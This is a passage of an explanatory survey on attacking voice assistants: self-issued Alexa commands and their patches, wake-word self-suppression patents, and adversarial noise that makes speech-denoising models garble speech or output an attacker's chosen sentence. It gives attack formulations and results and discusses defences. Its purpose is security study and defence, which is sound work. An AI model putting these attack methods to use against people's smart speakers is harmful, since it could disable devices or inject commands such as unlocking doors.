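The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. All three were still open that November. *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, a doctoral thesis (Esposito, 2023), reports that Amazon released fixes between December 2021 and January 2022 that blocked the radio route and the long silences as the researchers had demonstrated them.

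Esposito calls the flaws only partially fixed, and mentions no fix for the Bluetooth route or the missing volume drop. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* also reported that an attacker close enough to pair with the Echo could still exploit the problem after Amazon's patch. The US standards agency NIST gave the main flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, far above Amazon's rating. That score seems too high for an attack that requires either someone nearby or an owner who opens a malicious skill.

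Loynds (2026), in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, found no widely known, unpatched way to take over a current Alexa device remotely. Loynds writes that someone who pairs with one over Bluetooth could still control it with recorded sounds, but would have to be on the owner's property.

### Telling the device's own voice from the owner's

A device could ignore wake words while it is playing audio, but then users couldn't stop a song by saying "Alexa, stop." Pausing playback at every wake word, as the Echo does with skills' audio clips, would cut off most recorded commands, but it would also interrupt music after every false detection.

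Amazon was working on the problem long before the attack. *Detecting self-generated wake expressions* (2017), a patent it filed in 2013, uses the direction of sound to tell whether the wake word came from the device itself. The example device has six microphones in a circle on top and a loudspeaker below that sends sound in all directions. Beamforming produces a separate signal for each direction, and a detector checks each one for the wake word. The word probably came from the device if most of the signals contain it, and from a person if only one or two do, since a person's voice may also reflect off a wall. The device can also learn the usual pattern by playing the wake word to itself, which helps when its surroundings make its own sound uneven.

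Yang, Zhang and Heit (2022), in *Wake Suppression For Audio Playing And Listening Devices*, a patent application from the speech company SoundHound, instead use the playback signal. One detector listens to the microphone and another checks the audio that is about to play. In one version, the device ignores a wake word if the playback detector found it before the microphone detector did. With a time limit W, the rule is:

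ignore the wake word if 0 < t_microphone − t_playback ≤ W

Suppose an Echo is playing a podcast in which someone says "Alexa", and W is 200 milliseconds. The playback detector finds the word at 0 milliseconds. The microphone detector finds it at 90 milliseconds, after the sound has travelled from the loudspeaker to the microphones. This is roughly the lag that Esposito had to correct in recordings made with an Echo Dot. The difference is less than W, so the device ignores the word. If the owner then says "Alexa" and the microphone detector finds it at 600 milliseconds, the device responds. If the podcast contains no wake word, the playback detector detects nothing and the owner can wake the device at any time.

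The rule can make the device miss the owner's wake word when it nearly coincides with one in the playback. If the microphone detector finds the owner's "Alexa" at 150 milliseconds, the device ignores it along with the podcast's. Someone who controlled the playback might exploit this by playing quiet wake words one after another. If each lasts half a second and blocks the owner for 200 milliseconds, the device would miss about two in five of the owner's attempts. With a limit of half a second or more, it could miss them all. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture.

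Another claim in the same application reverses the order, so that the device ignores a wake word if the microphone detector finds it shortly before the playback detector does. This may be meant for a television that sends its audio to the assistant by radio, since sound crosses three metres in about 9 milliseconds and a wireless link can easily take longer.

To avoid rejecting the owner, Yang and colleagues also suggest storing the audio around the played wake word and comparing it with what the microphone picked up. The device ignores the wake word only if the two match. Matching them is hard because the loudspeaker, room reflections and background noise all change the recording. Esposito writes that simpler methods from several patents "do not seem to work", but reports no detailed test of them.

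Esposito's own solution uses a neural network to make the comparison. The network reduces the played audio and the recorded audio to 20 numbers each, a and b, and the device calculates the distance between them:

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

The network is trained to give a pair of recordings a larger distance when a person is speaking over the playback and a smaller one when the command is part of the playback. If the distance is 0.4 or less, the device rejects the command. Esposito trained the network on 35 pairs of recordings and altered copies of them. Over ten training runs, it correctly classified an average of 97% of another 35 pairs.

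The network did less well in new conditions, catching only four of ten self-issued commands when Esposito changed the playback volume from 5 to 3 or 7. It also rejected one in ten genuine commands. Each decision took nearly four seconds on a small computer about as powerful as an Echo Dot, compared with less than one second on a cloud server.

Amazon still tells advertisers that it has no reliable way to stop a device from waking itself. It recommends that they write "just ask" or "tell your device" instead of the wake word. If an advertisement that plays on an Alexa device must contain the wake word, Amazon can take additional steps but does not guarantee that they will work.

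## Hidden noise that made four noise-suppression models garble speech

A noise-suppression model outputs sound that the wake-word detector or speech recogniser then has to use. If the model destroys the speech, later stages can't restore it unless the device has kept the original signal. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) computed very quiet noise that made four publicly available models turn clear speech into gibberish. Before the models processed the altered speech, people could still understand it, and most had trouble telling that noise had been added.

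### Training a model to remove noise

Engineers train these models much as Amazon trained its detector to cope with music, by mixing recorded noise into clean speech. The correct answer is now the clean recording itself rather than a label:

minimise over θ:  E[ D( f_θ(r ∗ s + α · n), s ) ]

As before, s is a speech recording, r a room impulse response, n a piece of noise and α the gain that sets the SNR. The model f outputs a waveform the same length as its input, and D measures how far this waveform is from the clean speech. Some engineers leave out the reverberation, while others include it but use the reverberant speech as the training target, so the model learns to remove the noise but keep the room's reflections.

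The simplest choice for D is the average absolute difference between corresponding samples. If three samples of the clean speech are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05, and the model outputs 0.18, −0.10 and 0.09, D is 0.02. Défossez, Synnaeve and Adi (2020) use this measure to train Demucs, one of the four models that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked, in *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain*. Lu, Ai and Ling (2023) train MP-SENet, another of the four, in *Explicit Estimation of Magnitude and Phase Spectra in Parallel*. Their measure compares the output with the clean speech in several ways and adds a second network that predicts a standard score of perceived quality.

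Much of the training data comes from a series of competitions that Microsoft organised. *ICASSP 2022 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Dubey, Gopal and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 62,000 noise clips in 150 categories, totalling 181 hours, with 248 measured room responses and about 60,000 simulated ones. Lu and colleagues mixed 500 hours of speech with noise from an earlier release to make 3,000 hours of training audio at SNRs from −5 to 15 dB. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) instead describes mixtures from 0 to 40 dB, and *ARECHO* (2025) describes a recipe with SNRs from −5 to 20 dB and reverberation in a quarter of the clips. The method has hardly changed, since the *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) still simulates its training data from separate recordings of speech, noise and rooms.

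### How a mask separates speech from noise

Many models work on a spectrogram, which divides sound into cells, each covering a short moment and a narrow band of frequencies. They estimate a number for each cell of the noisy spectrogram and multiply the cell by that number to produce the output. The grid of numbers is called a time-frequency mask. Wang and Chen (2017), in *Supervised Speech Separation Based on Deep Learning*, trace the idea to research on how people pick out one sound from a mixture.

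The table shows three cells from an invented recording. For simplicity, the speech and noise waves line up in each cell, so their amplitudes add.

| Cell | Speech | Noise | Mixture | Correct mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud part of a vowel | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Faint consonant | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pause between words | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model receives only the mixture, so it has to estimate the mask from patterns it learned in training. If a small change to the input makes it output 0.1, 1 and 1 instead, the vowel shrinks to 1 and the other two cells pass through with all their noise. An attacker who wanted to cancel that much of the vowel directly would have to add an opposing wave almost as strong as the vowel. An attack on the mask needs only enough sound to change the estimate, because the resulting mask suppresses the vowel.

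Real waves seldom line up, so some models also correct their timing by using complex numbers in the mask, which can shift a wave as well as shrink it. A mask can also amplify. MP-SENet's limits allow it to raise a cell's amplitude about tenfold, which helps where noise has cancelled part of the speech but also gives an attacker more amplification to exploit. Masks can't fully explain the weakness, because Demucs turns one waveform directly into another without a mask and was just as vulnerable.

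### Steady noise, music and other voices

Older methods measure the noise while nobody is speaking and subtract it afterwards. If a fan contributes 3 units of power to a frequency band during a pause, and the band rises to 12 when somebody speaks, subtraction leaves about 9 units of speech. Wang and Chen point out that this assumes the noise doesn't change, or at least changes less than speech does. If the background is music, a new chord might raise it from 3 units to 8 just as the person begins to talk, and subtracting 3 would leave 5 units of music in the output.

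Neural networks handle changing noise much better than older methods because they can learn what both speech and noise look like in a spectrogram. Défossez and colleagues mention crowd babble as another sound that older methods handled poorly and neural networks suppress better. A single clear voice from a television is a different problem because it has all the properties by which the model recognises speech.

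Training reinforces this. Dubey and colleagues used a speech detector to remove every noise clip that contained voices, and they included about ten hours of professional singing in the clean speech. A model trained on this data learns to keep anyone's voice, and may well keep the vocals of a song. The competition had a separate track for models that preserve only one person's voice. These models need a sample of that voice, which in the competition was two and a half minutes long. A home assistant without such a sample can't rely on noise suppression to remove the television's dialogue.

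### Why a denoiser might be expected to remove an attack

Noise-suppression models learn to remove sounds added to speech, and adversarial perturbations are such sounds. There is some evidence that these models weaken perturbations aimed at other models. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with perturbations that keep software from identifying a speaker. Methods designed without knowledge of the perturbations, including denoisers trained on ordinary noise, reduced their effect but could not remove them, and somewhat damaged the speech.

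A remover trained on examples of the attack largely eliminated perturbations that a generator network had produced in a single pass, but it hardly reduced those computed step by step from gradients. Chen and colleagues could remove perturbations almost completely only when they trained the generator and the remover together, which a real attacker would have no reason to allow.

Those experiments did not target the denoiser. An attacker who has its weights can include the denoiser in the calculation and revise any perturbation that it would remove. Training a denoiser to perform well on average over random noise does not guarantee that it will withstand a sound chosen this way, as the earlier comparison of typical and worst noise showed.

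Dong, Yan and Wang had already attacked two older denoisers, SEGAN and MetricGAN+, in *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System* (2023). They presented the attack as protection for people whose phones might be eavesdropping. They computed perturbations that pushed the denoisers' output towards silence, so that an eavesdropper's software would erase the words when it cleaned a recording before transcribing it. The word error rate between transcripts of the denoised speech with and without the attack reached 89%.

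Dong and colleagues used speech that was already very noisy, with SNRs from −8 to 8 dB, and had no reverberation. They call the perturbations almost imperceptible but report no listening test, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe them as audible. It therefore remained unclear whether an attack could work on fairly clean speech, which has much less noise to mask a perturbation.

### Computing noise that hides under speech

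Schwarzer and colleagues attacked Demucs, MP-SENet, FRCRN and Full-SubNet+, all of which anyone can download. They needed a measure of success that reflects whether people can understand the output, and they chose short-time objective intelligibility (STOI). This score compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls in the output with how it does so in the clean speech. A perfect match scores 1, and a score near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. The attack is then:

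minimise over δ:  STOI( f(x + δ), s ),  with δ below the masking threshold everywhere

Here x is the noisy recording, f the noise-suppression model, s the clean speech and δ the perturbation.

They did not use the average squared difference between waveforms, a common alternative, because delaying speech by a few milliseconds makes that difference very large without making the words harder to understand. In their tests, attacks based on it often increased the difference just by getting the model to leave the background noise in. Neural networks that estimate speech quality were no better, because the attack fooled the estimator instead of spoiling the speech.

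The researchers used projected gradient descent and limited the perturbation in each spectrogram cell to 12 dB below the psychoacoustic masking threshold, or about a sixteenth of its power. They added this margin because listeners in earlier studies had heard perturbations that stayed just below the threshold. For example, if a cell's threshold is 40 dB, its limit is 28 dB. If a step leaves the perturbation in that cell at 34 dB, the program multiplies its amplitude by 10^(−6/20), or about 0.5, to bring it back to the limit.

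Their thresholds also allow for masking in time, which in their model extends up to 100 milliseconds after a loud sound but only 20 milliseconds before it. When they left this out in a check on one recording, they had to loosen the limit by 3.6 dB to do the same damage.

Masking sets a fixed limit on the perturbation here, whereas *Adversarial Music* treats it as a penalty. The drawback is that the perturbation is specific to one recording, because the masking thresholds come from that recording.

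### What happened to the four models

The speech clips were recordings of people reading English aloud. They lasted ten seconds, or five for MP-SENet because it used too much memory. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked 20 utterances for each model in each setting, with and without reverberation and with background noise from −10 to 70 dB SNR. They ran each attack for about an hour on a data-centre graphics processor, enough for 5,000 to 20,000 steps depending on the model.

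The attack worked in practically every setting. At a background SNR of 70 dB, the noise has a ten-millionth of the speech's power and is too quiet to mask the perturbation, so the speech itself must have masked it. The researchers also compared the models using 5,000 steps for each, with reverberation and a background SNR of 30 dB. The table shows the average change in STOI score from each model's input to its output over 20 utterances.

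| Model | Works on | Parameters | Change without attack | Change with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Waveform | 33.5 million | +0.03 | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | Spectrogram | 10.3 million | +0.06 | −1.03 |
| Full-SubNet+ | Spectrogram | 8.7 million | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrogram | 2.3 million | +0.04 | −1.26 |

The input can't score above 1, so a drop of more than 1 puts the output's score below zero. For three of the models, the energy in the output had a slight tendency to fall when the speech got louder. Size made no obvious difference, as the largest and smallest models both failed.

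A score can be misleading when the attack has been optimised to lower it, so Schwarzer and colleagues also used four measures that were not part of the optimisation, including the accuracy of the speech recogniser Whisper. They then tested the audio on people.

Full-SubNet+ did better than the others because its gradients often grew to 10³⁰ or more while the researchers were computing the attack, which made the calculation unstable. The model may still have the weakness, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might find it. Schwarzer and colleagues regard the protection as easy to overcome, but they base this on earlier research and didn't overcome it themselves. The damage varied a lot from one utterance to the next, so some speech probably came through fairly well.

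### The test with fifteen audio researchers

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory took part in the listening study. They first transcribed 18 five-second clips. Six were attacked recordings before noise suppression, six were the models' output from recordings without the attack, and six were the models' output from attacked recordings. The study left out Full-SubNet+ and used background SNRs of 30 and 50 dB with reverberation. For these clips, the attack lowered the masking thresholds by 16 dB instead of 12.

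Participants got almost no words right when they transcribed the models' output from attacked input, but they transcribed the attacked input itself and the normal output reasonably well. With 95% confidence, word accuracy for the attacked output was at least 46 percentage points lower than for the attacked input, and the gap to the normal output was about as large. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the difference is very large and doesn't depend on any automatic score. The evidence for each individual model is weaker, because there were only two attacked outputs per model.

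The participants then tried to tell attacked from clean input in 12 pairs of clips. They were right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Schwarzer and colleagues' cautious statistical test, which allows for differences among people and among clips, put the lower limit on accuracy at 47.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

That doesn't establish that nobody could hear the noise. If all 180 judgements had been independent, 59% would be about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, which most researchers would call significant. The judgements weren't independent, because everyone heard the same clips, but the researchers concede that a less conservative test might reach a different conclusion. Results also varied considerably across participants and clips. Some of the perturbations were probably audible to some trained listeners comparing clips closely, likely on good headphones.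 A person talking to a smart speaker across a kitchen would be much less likely to notice them.

### Attacks that didn't work

Perturbations computed on one model had essentially no effect on the other three. Those models still raised the STOI score by 0.03 to 0.08, about as much as they do without an attack. Perturbations didn't transfer even between three published versions of Demucs. Schwarzer and colleagues then tried to make transfer easier by computing perturbations on two of those versions at once and removing the 12 dB reduction. The third version's output got somewhat worse but stayed intelligible.

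This is surprising, given how well adversarial music transferred to the Echo. It also differs from the finding in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models* (2026) that the main types of image denoiser share almost the same set of adversarial examples. The strict limit on loudness is a more likely cause of the failure with speech than differences in design, which can't fully explain it because the three versions of Demucs have much in common. Perturbations with more energy have more room for patterns that several models share.

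Dong and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Their louder perturbations for MetricGAN+ raised its word error rate by 58 points and SEGAN's by 20. They describe transfer as weak and welcome that weakness, because friendly software could still process the protected speech. But perturbations computed on SEGAN raised MetricGAN+'s word error rate slightly more than SEGAN's own. Two models are too few to tell how common this is.

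Schwarzer and colleagues also found no effective universal perturbation that people couldn't hear. They made the task as easy as they could by keeping the room and background noise the same while the speech varied. The perturbation had to be inaudible with every utterance, so in each cell they used the lowest threshold among the utterances. If three utterances allow 50, 45 and 12 dB in a cell, the limit is 12 dB. With enough sentences, almost every cell coincides with a pause in one of them, and only the background noise is left to mask the perturbation. The resulting perturbations made the output only slightly worse.

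Getting a model to output chosen words didn't really work either. The researchers rewarded the attack for making the output more similar to a target, another recording of the same speaker, than to the original speech. The STOI score between the output and the target rose above 0.5 in some cases, but a listener could make out "at most a faint robotic hint" of the target. Speech with a very low STOI score is unintelligible, but a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, did make models of this kind output a different sentence.

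### Simulated rooms

All the attacks up to this point added the perturbation directly to a digital file. To simulate an attack over the air, Schwarzer and colleagues passed the speech, the background noise and the perturbation through a room impulse response:

minimise over δ:  STOI( f( r ∗ (s + b + δ) ), s ),  with r ∗ δ below the masking threshold

Here b is the background noise. The limit now applies to the perturbation after the room has altered it, which makes the calculation much harder. The program can no longer simply turn down the cells that are too loud, because reflections make each sample of δ affect many later moments. The researchers approximately reversed the room's effect and used a second gradient search to reduce whatever still exceeded the limit.

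Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet remained highly vulnerable. Full-SubNet+ became even more unstable, which protected it further. The researchers had to loosen the limit by lowering the thresholds 6 dB instead of 12, which made the speech crackle slightly. The listening study didn't include these clips.

With responses recorded in real rooms, STOI still fell by more than 0.4 when the background SNR was 30 dB or lower. That is serious damage, but much less than in the digital tests, where STOI fell by more than 1. The attack also depended more on background noise than it did with simulated rooms.

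These tests are easier than a real attack in two ways. The attacker knows the exact room response in advance instead of having to allow for many possible rooms. The same response is also applied to the speech and the perturbation, as if the talker and the attacker's loudspeaker were in the same spot. Adversarial music worked in a real room despite this second simplification, but it didn't have to stay hidden beneath the speech.

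Timing may be an even bigger obstacle. At 1,000 Hz, a wave goes from peak to trough in half a millisecond, and sound travels 17 centimetres in that time. If the talker leaned forward that far, the perturbation and the speech would no longer line up at the microphone as calculated. Schwarzer and colleagues report no test with the perturbation slightly early or late. They acknowledge that real loudspeakers add distortion, and that automatic gain control and audio compression could also weaken the attack.

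### Adding white noise before the model

The researchers' simplest defence was to add random white noise to the attacked recording before passing it to the noise-suppression model. This noise partly covers the perturbation, whose effect depends on fine details. White noise with about a thirtieth of the speech's power (an SNR of 15 dB) largely removed the effect of the attack. At 0 dB, the results were worse again because the noise also covered the speech.

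The white noise gave only partial protection. The output never returned to its normal quality, and noise strong enough to help also made the model work less well on ordinary speech. The attacker also didn't know about the defence. Someone who expected white noise could average over many random samples of it while computing the perturbation, and might find one that still works. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Schwarzer and colleagues argue that well-informed defenders have the advantage for now, since the noise stops attackers who don't expect it and nobody has yet carried out the attack in a real room.

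White noise at 15 dB weakened the attack, even though the attack had worked with background noise at −10 dB, which has ten times the power of the speech. The attacker had calculated the perturbation using the exact recording of the background noise, so the perturbation could exploit that noise, whereas the white noise was added afterwards. In a real home, an attacker can't predict the sound of a kettle or a passing car, so ordinary household noise might provide some of the same protection, although nobody has tested this.

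### What this means for an assistant at home

Schwarzer and colleagues tested no commercial loudspeaker, and many assistants may not contain a model of this kind.

Manufacturers have a reason to be wary of noise suppression even without attackers. In the 2022 competition, every entry in the general track lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's speech recogniser. The winner raised listeners' ratings of the background by about two and a half points on a five-point scale but lowered the recogniser's word accuracy by two percentage points. With a different recogniser, Défossez and colleagues found that processing speech at 0 dB SNR with Demucs first reduced the word error rate from 12.0% to 6.9%. The benefit probably depends on how well the recogniser already copes with noise.

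If a device uses noise suppression, the attacker needs that exact model, which is easy to get when the manufacturer has adopted an open-source one without changes. If the model is private, or the manufacturer has retrained an open-source one, the failed transfer tests suggest that a perturbation this quiet would have no effect.

The attacker must also know what the person will say, because each perturbation fits one recording and takes about an hour to compute. Requests to an assistant vary too much for that, but everyone says the same wake word, such as "Alexa", so an attacker could prepare for it in advance. Any conclusions drawn from this are inference, since nobody appears to have attacked a wake word through a noise-suppression model.

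The failed universal perturbations don't rule out such an attack. The researchers used different sentences, and recordings of a single word have much more in common, so the lowest threshold in each cell should be higher. The attack also might not need to turn the model's output into gibberish, because a small detector could miss a word that a person would still understand. But the detector might instead recognise a word that people can't, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

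People say "Alexa" at different speeds and pitches, from different places, and without warning. An attacker could play the perturbation in a loop, but would lose the method's main advantage because nothing hides the noise when the room is quiet. Making the perturbation louder would help with different voices and rooms, but it would then be much like adversarial music, and plain loud noise might work as well.

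The risk is probably greatest for someone who uses a communication aid that plays the same synthetic "Alexa" every time. An attacker could record that sound and compute a perturbation for it alone, which is close to what Schwarzer and colleagues did. The attacker would still need the device's model and a good estimate of the room's acoustics, and would have to start the noise at almost exactly the same moment as the word.

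## Noise suppression made to output a different sentence

Making a noise-suppression model output gibberish can only stop an assistant from working, but an attacker who could choose the words might turn a question about the weather into an instruction to unlock a door before it reaches the speech recogniser. Makarov and colleagues got noise-suppression models to replace one sentence with another, though the settings that worked best probably left the added noise easy to hear.

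In *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2022) had already made the older model MetricGAN+ turn a sentence about an insurance claim into one about making a final decision. Transcripts of its output had an average word error rate of 33.75% against the target sentence, but the experiment used only one pair of sentences, at several noise levels. Makarov and colleagues used 100 pairs and compared three designs.

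### Three designs on one network

Published models are hard to compare because they differ in size and training data as well as design. Makarov and colleagues therefore trained their three models on the same 86 hours of speech, using the same basic network. The network takes in a spectrogram in which each cell holds a complex number representing the sound's strength and timing.

The network either predicts the clean spectrogram directly or outputs a mask of complex numbers, which is multiplied by the recording's spectrogram. The mask's real and imaginary parts lie between −2 and 2, so it can increase a cell's magnitude at most 2.8 times. Masking therefore can't create much speech where the recording has almost none, whereas direct prediction can.

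The third design is a diffusion model called SGMSE+, which builds its output gradually. During training, the program blends clean speech towards the noisy recording while adding random noise, and the network learns to reverse this. To clean a new recording, the model adds random noise to it and then takes 25 steps of roughly this form:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δ · [ g² · s(xₖ, Y) − f(xₖ, Y) ] + g · √Δ · zₖ

Here xₖ is the spectrogram after k steps, Y is the noisy recording and Δ is the step size. The function f describes the drift towards the recording during training, so subtracting it reverses that drift. The network's output s estimates which change would make xₖ more like speech at that step. The last term adds fresh random noise zₖ, whose strength g changes from step to step. Because of this noise, the same recording gives a slightly different result each time.

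### Aiming at the attacker's sentence

The attack looks for a perturbation that brings the model's output close to a clean recording of another sentence:

minimise over δ:  Σ | F(Y + δ) − A |²,  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

F is the noise-suppression model, A is the spectrogram of the attacker's sentence, and the sum runs over all cells. The energy limit ε applies to ‖δ‖, the square root of the perturbation's total energy. Projected gradient descent enforces this limit by scaling down the whole perturbation.

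Psychoacoustic masking provides a second limit. Before each step, the program calculates how much room is left in every cell:

room = masking threshold + λ − level of the perturbation

It replaces negative values with zero, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and multiplies each cell's step by its result. Suppose a cell has a threshold of 40 dB and the tolerance λ is 20 dB, which puts the limit at 60 dB. A perturbation at 50 dB is 10 dB below that limit. If the largest such gap in any cell is 40 dB, this cell's step is scaled to a quarter of its full size, and at 60 dB the step is zero. A tolerance of 20 dB permits a hundred times the power that the speech and noise should hide, and one large step can overshoot even that limit.

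The attacker had full access to the model and the complete recording, and added the perturbation to a digital file. Each attack ran for 150 steps.

### Success against audibility

Makarov and colleagues drew their pairs at random from recordings of six speakers, so most pairs probably combined two different voices. The recordings already contained background noise, at SNRs from −2.5 to 17.5 dB. Five versions of the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each output, and the researchers averaged the word error rates:

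word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the attacker's sentence

A low rate means the attack succeeded, and extra words can push the rate above 1. The table also shows how much quieter the perturbation was than the recording, and how similar the attacked recording sounds to the original, as scored automatically by POLQA on a scale from 1 to about 4.75.

| Design | Tolerance λ | Energy limit ε | Word error rate | Recording relative to perturbation | POLQA of attacked recording |
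|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | none | none | 0.02 | −2.9 dB | 1.34 |
| Direct prediction | 20 dB | 15 | 0.17 | 5.6 dB | 2.26 |
| Direct prediction | 20 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| Direct prediction | 20 dB | 6 | 0.45 | 21.2 dB | 4.03 |
| Direct prediction | 20 dB | 3 | 1.17 | 32.5 dB | 4.59 |
| Direct prediction | 0 dB | 10 | 1.37 | 7.9 dB | 2.55 |
| Masking | 20 dB | 10 | 0.23 | 12.9 dB | 3.14 |
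| Diffusion | none | none | 0.47 | −11.0 dB | 1.12 |
| Diffusion | 20 dB | 10 | 0.80 | 7.9 dB | 2.80 |

Without limits, direct prediction produced the attacker's sentence almost perfectly, but the perturbation had about twice the power of the recording. With that much power, an attacker could play the other sentence over the first, and the model might well keep the louder voice. The researchers didn't test this. The missing test matters less for the result at a tolerance of 20 dB and an energy limit of 10, where the perturbation had only a nineteenth of the recording's power.

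The average error rate of 0.20 may understate how often that attack worked. The standard deviation was 1.02, which is very large for a quantity that can't go below zero. One output with an error rate of 10 and 99 with rates near 0.1 would give about these figures. Speech recognisers sometimes repeat a phrase many times when the audio is unclear, so a few such transcripts could have raised the average.

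The attack failed when the perturbation was quiet enough to leave the recording almost unchanged. Lowering the energy limit to 3 raised POLQA to 4.59, but the word error rate rose to 1.17. A limit of 6 is the most interesting compromise, because the recording still scored 4.03 and the output matched much of the attacker's sentence. Makarov and colleagues ran no listening test, so it's unclear whether people would notice the noise at that setting.

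The masking tolerance was less effective at hiding the attack. Tightening it from 20 to 0 dB ruined the attack, yet the perturbation became louder on average and POLQA fell from 3.19 to 2.55. The tolerance controls where the perturbation can grow, but the energy limit has more effect on its loudness.

Masking was about as vulnerable as direct prediction, since the difference between 0.20 and 0.23 means little with such a wide spread. Diffusion resisted the attack much better. Its rate of 0.80 means the attack nearly failed, because two unrelated sentences should give a rate of around 1, even though the perturbation was 5 dB louder.

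### Why the same idea failed on four other models

Schwarzer and colleagues had also tried to make models output chosen speech, but people could barely make out the target, most likely because the perturbations were too quiet. They were kept 12 dB below the masking threshold, while a tolerance of 20 dB allows perturbations up to 20 dB above it. The two thresholds are calculated slightly differently, but the nominal gap is 32 dB, or about 1,600 times the power. Makarov and colleagues' own attack also failed at the lowest energy limit, which supports this explanation.

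The objectives also differed. Schwarzer and colleagues optimized for a high STOI score against the target, but a high score doesn't guarantee clear words. Matching the target's spectrogram cell by cell is stricter, because an output that comes close enough must sound like the target.

Differences between speakers don't seem to prevent such attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues found that only targets in the original speaker's voice had any effect, but Makarov and colleagues succeeded with random pairs. Schwarzer and colleagues' limited success wasn't due to a short search either, as they used at least 5,000 steps.

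The results may disagree partly because the two groups judged success differently. Whisper can sometimes transcribe speech that a person would find faint or distorted, and the direct-prediction outputs at a tolerance of 20 dB and a limit of 10 had an estimated quality of only 2.5 out of 5. The groups also attacked different models, so the clearest test would be to attack Demucs and the others with the spectrogram objective, first within the strict masking limit and then within a looser one.

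### Why random steps hinder the attacker

To compute a gradient through the diffusion model, the attacker has to run it with one series of random numbers. The gradient shows how to change the perturbation for that run, but the next run uses different numbers and may need a different change. Suppose the part of the gradient that is useful in every run has length 1, and the part that depends on the random numbers has length 3 and is perpendicular to it. The cosine between the gradient and the useful direction is then 1 ÷ √(1 + 9), or about 0.32, so most of each step is wasted.

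Makarov and colleagues tested this by freezing the random numbers, so that every run was identical. They did so only for attacks without limits:

| Diffusion model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Standard, 25 steps | 0.47 |
| Frozen random numbers | 0.27 |
| 15 steps | 0.22 |
| 35 steps | 0.57 |
| Trained with less added noise | 0.69 |
| Trained with more added noise | 0.28 |

Freezing the random numbers helped the attacker a lot, but the rate was still far above the 0.02 for direct prediction, and the perturbation had about six times the power of the recording. So something besides randomness must make the diffusion model harder to attack. The length of the calculation may be one reason, since the gradient has to pass back through 25 runs of the network. All the attacks stopped after 150 steps, so a longer search might have done better.

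Extra steps add both randomness and length, so the effect of the number of steps fits either explanation. *ADBM* (2024), a study of diffusion models that clean images before classification, separated the two. Using fewer steps made a version with random steps less robust but had little effect on a version without them, which suggests that randomness, not length, is the cause.

Training the model with more noise made the attack easier, although it should have helped if randomness were the model's only protection. A model that starts from a noisier signal has to invent more of the speech, which may give an attacker more freedom to change the words. This is a guess, as Makarov and colleagues offer no explanation.

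### Whether diffusion models are robust "by design"

Makarov and colleagues conclude that diffusion models with random steps are robust to these attacks "by design". They didn't try the obvious countermeasure, which is to average the gradient over n random runs before each step:

average gradient = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L( F(Y + δ; zᵢ), A )

Here L is the distance from the attacker's sentence and zᵢ is the series of random numbers in run i. In the example above, averaging 25 runs would cut the random part from 3 to 0.6 and raise the cosine from 0.32 to 0.86. Each step would take 25 times as much computing, which is demanding but feasible for an attacker who prepares the perturbation in advance.

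Image research gives good reason to expect such an attack to do better. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reviews tests of DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before a classifier sees them. In the original evaluation, the classifier was right on 70.64% of attacked images. Attacks that averaged over random runs and used full gradients reduced this to about 47%, and controlling the randomness reduced it to 16.8%.

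But averaging doesn't remove all the protection. Liu and Wei found that the random numbers affected the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. One perturbation may not work on every run, however accurately the attacker computes the average. The 16.8% figure also depends on the attacker being able to control or predict the random numbers. That would be realistic only if the device's software started from the same seed every time.

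The comparison with image cleaning has another weakness. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that when diffusion models clean attacked speech, the protection comes largely from the noise they add at the start, which covers the perturbation. SGMSE+ also gives its network the original recording Y, without that noise, at every step. The perturbation therefore reaches the network uncovered, so SGMSE+ may be easier to attack than these purifiers.

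A model that resists producing an attacker's chosen sentence may also fail to preserve what the speaker said. Makarov and colleagues don't report how much of the original speech survived in the diffusion model's output. The output's estimated quality was only 2.1 out of 5 at a tolerance of 20 dB and an energy limit of 10, so the speech may well have suffered. An attacker who wanted only to stop an assistant from carrying out a request could garble it, and the experiment doesn't test an attack with that aim. It would be fairer to describe the diffusion model as "harder to steer with a simple attack" than as robust by design.

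### Running a diffusion model on a smart speaker

The original SGMSE+ is far too slow for a smart speaker. In *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026) found that with 30 steps it needed at least 60 times as much computation as models that process the sound in one pass, and they saw no clear gain in quality to justify the extra computation.

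*Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (Lay, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster version that spreads the diffusion steps over successive frames of sound, so the network runs only once for each new frame. The model runs in real time on a laptop's graphics processor, with a built-in delay of 32 to 176 milliseconds.

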